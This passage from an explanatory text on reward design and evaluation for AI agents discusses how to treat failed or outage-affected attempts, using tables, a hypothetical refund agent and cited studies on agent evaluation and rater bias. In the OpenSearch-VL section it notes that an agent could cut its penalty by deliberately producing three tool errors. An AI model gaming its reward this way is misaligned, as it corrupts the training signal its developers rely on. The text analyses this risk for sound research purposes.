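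This condition failed when Shang and colleagues discarded attempts that exceeded the length limit. An earlier method had recommended this to avoid punishing sound reasoning for being long, but the share of overlong attempts went up. Many of them contained repeated text, which training does little to discourage when it carries no penalty. The researchers went back to counting overlong attempts as failures.

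Discarding a failed attempt also wastes whatever the agent did well before the failure. In *OpenSearch-VL*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images by searching the web and using image tools. They treated an attempt as useful until it produced three tool errors in a row.

| Treatment of attempts with three errors in a row | Average score on three benchmarks |
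|---|---|
| Learn from the whole attempt | 67.6 |
| Discard the attempt | 67.7 |
| Learn only from the part before the errors | 69.1 |
| The same, but never make that part less likely | 71.8 |

Keeping the early part helped, and protecting it from blame helped more. But the rule doesn't distinguish between a search service that timed out and a request that the agent wrote incorrectly. The faulty calls fall in the part that training ignores, so the agent gets no direct penalty for them. The rule also penalizes a breakdown less than an ordinary wrong answer. When an attempt scores below the group's average, training normally makes all its steps less likely, but it leaves the early steps alone if three errors follow. On a question it can't answer, an agent could in principle reduce its penalty by making three errors. Accuracy rose over roughly 200 training steps, so any such effect was outweighed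 there, but longer training would give an agent more time to learn to do this.

### Four treatments of the same outage

A developer who has identified a circumstance can hold it constant, adjust for it statistically, discard the affected attempts, or leave them as they are. The refund agent's completion rates show how much this choice matters. As before, the payment tool is faulty half the time, working carefully costs 0.15 in extra computing, and the agent must decide how careful to be before it knows whether the tool works.

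| Treatment | Measured benefit of care | Benefit minus cost | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold constant, with a tool that always works | 0.10 | −0.05 | To be careless |
| Discard attempts with a faulty tool | 0.10 | −0.05 | To be careless |
| Adjust, by subtracting the average reward for the tool's condition | 0.20 | +0.05 | To be careful |
| Leave in | 0.20 | +0.05 | To be careful, but more slowly |

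Adjustment works best here because it removes the noise from outages and keeps the attempts where care matters most. Paired rollouts have a similar effect. This ranking assumes that outages are as common in the real shop as in training.

Tests that hold conditions constant can also miss important conduct. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harder Than the Task* that most benchmarks give the agent a clear objective, all the information it needs and the authority to act. This isolates technical ability, which they accept is sometimes essential, but leaves out much of what makes work in an organization difficult. In one of their examples, an employee has to find out when a group of colleagues officially joined a company after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the information is spread over a handbook, a merger agreement and several people, and some of it conflicts. Of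 522 prominent benchmarks, only 118 (23%) claimed to include any of the six organizational conditions the researchers looked for.

No single treatment suits every influence on the refund agent's reward.

| Influence on the reward | Suitable treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the request | Hold constant, by comparing attempts at the same request | The agent does not choose its customers |
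| Outage in the provider's records | Adjust | The agent's response to the outage should still count |
| Severity of a reviewer | Adjust, or let one reviewer compare both replies | Severity shifts all of a reviewer's scores |
| Customer's mood before the first message | Adjust if the shop has a record of it, otherwise leave in | The agent did not cause it, and it mostly adds noise |
| Customer's anger after a rude reply | Leave in | The agent caused it |
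| Scoring server fails at random | Discard | No score exists, and the agent could not have caused the failure |
| Payment errors after a burst of requests | Leave in | The agent's requests caused the extra errors |
| Agent runs out of memory or exceeds the length limit | Leave in, as a failure | An excuse would reward the habit that caused it |

The two rows about the customer's mood show why the time of measurement matters. If the shop adjusts for mood measured at the end of the conversation, it also removes the effect of the agent's manners.

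### Combining several measures

Luck can affect results, and scores of conduct leave things out, so it seems natural to use both. Cucina and Hayes make this case for employees, arguing that organizations should use several raters and supplement supervisors' ratings with work samples and job knowledge tests. They think employers should care about the part of performance that supervisors agree on, because employees change supervisors and often report to more than one.

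The benefit depends on whether the measures have different faults. Suppose that half the variance in each of two ratings comes from performance and half from bias. Each rating then correlates with performance at 0.71. The average of the two correlates at 0.82 if the biases are unrelated, but at only 0.73 if the biases correlate at 0.8. Adler and colleagues add that pooling may not resolve disagreements between raters in different roles, such as managers and customers.

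Hodge's (2010) master's thesis, *Issues In Validity Generalization The Criterion Problem*, combined two ratings of 378 employees at a large international financial institution, one of current performance and one of future potential. Employment tests predicted the separate ratings at least as well as the combined one. This counts against the idea that adding a second rating automatically repairs the first. It is weaker evidence about combining different methods, because both ratings were subjective and could share the same biases. A contaminated criterion can also be easier to predict than a sound one.

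*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) borrows directly from this research. It cites the study by Scullen and colleagues on how much of a rating comes from the rater, and suggests reviewing an AI agent as a company reviews an employee. It scores whether the agent ran correctly, how good its answer was, what the user experienced and whether the result lasted. Conduct, meaning whether the agent followed its instructions, is a constraint that applies throughout. The paper reports these components side by side because a weighted total can encourage improving one part at the expense of another.

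Their main test used a business-analysis agent that their own team operates. At least one component flagged a problem in 55 of the 107 conversations they examined closely, but the check for technical failures flagged only 6. Return visits could also mislead as a sign of success, since users were more likely to return within a week after a failure (79.1%) than after a success (60.4%), partly to repeat the failed request.

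Ren and Ahn also compared two ways of judging answers. When two AI models answered specific yes-or-no questions about each answer, 86% of the variance in scores came from differences between the answers, compared with 81% when the models gave an overall score from 1 to 5. When the models judged how a conversation had gone for the user, the questions raised their agreement from 0.63 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is more encouraging than what psychologists found with behaviour scales. But both judges were Claude models, which may share the same mistakes, and Ren and Ahn acknowledge that agreement between models doesn't prove them right. In one case, judges who saw only about 6% of the text of long reports found 90% of the reports free of contradictions. When they read the full text, they found only 1 of 20 free of contradictions.

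The proposal is for evaluating agents, where several scores can be reported separately. Training has to combine them into a single signal. One way to treat conduct as a constraint in training is to give the refund agent its reward only if it checked the policy. The coat conversation's reward would then fall from 1 to 0. The kettle conversation would still earn only 0.125, because a constraint can only withhold undeserved reward, not restore reward that the agent lost to an outage.
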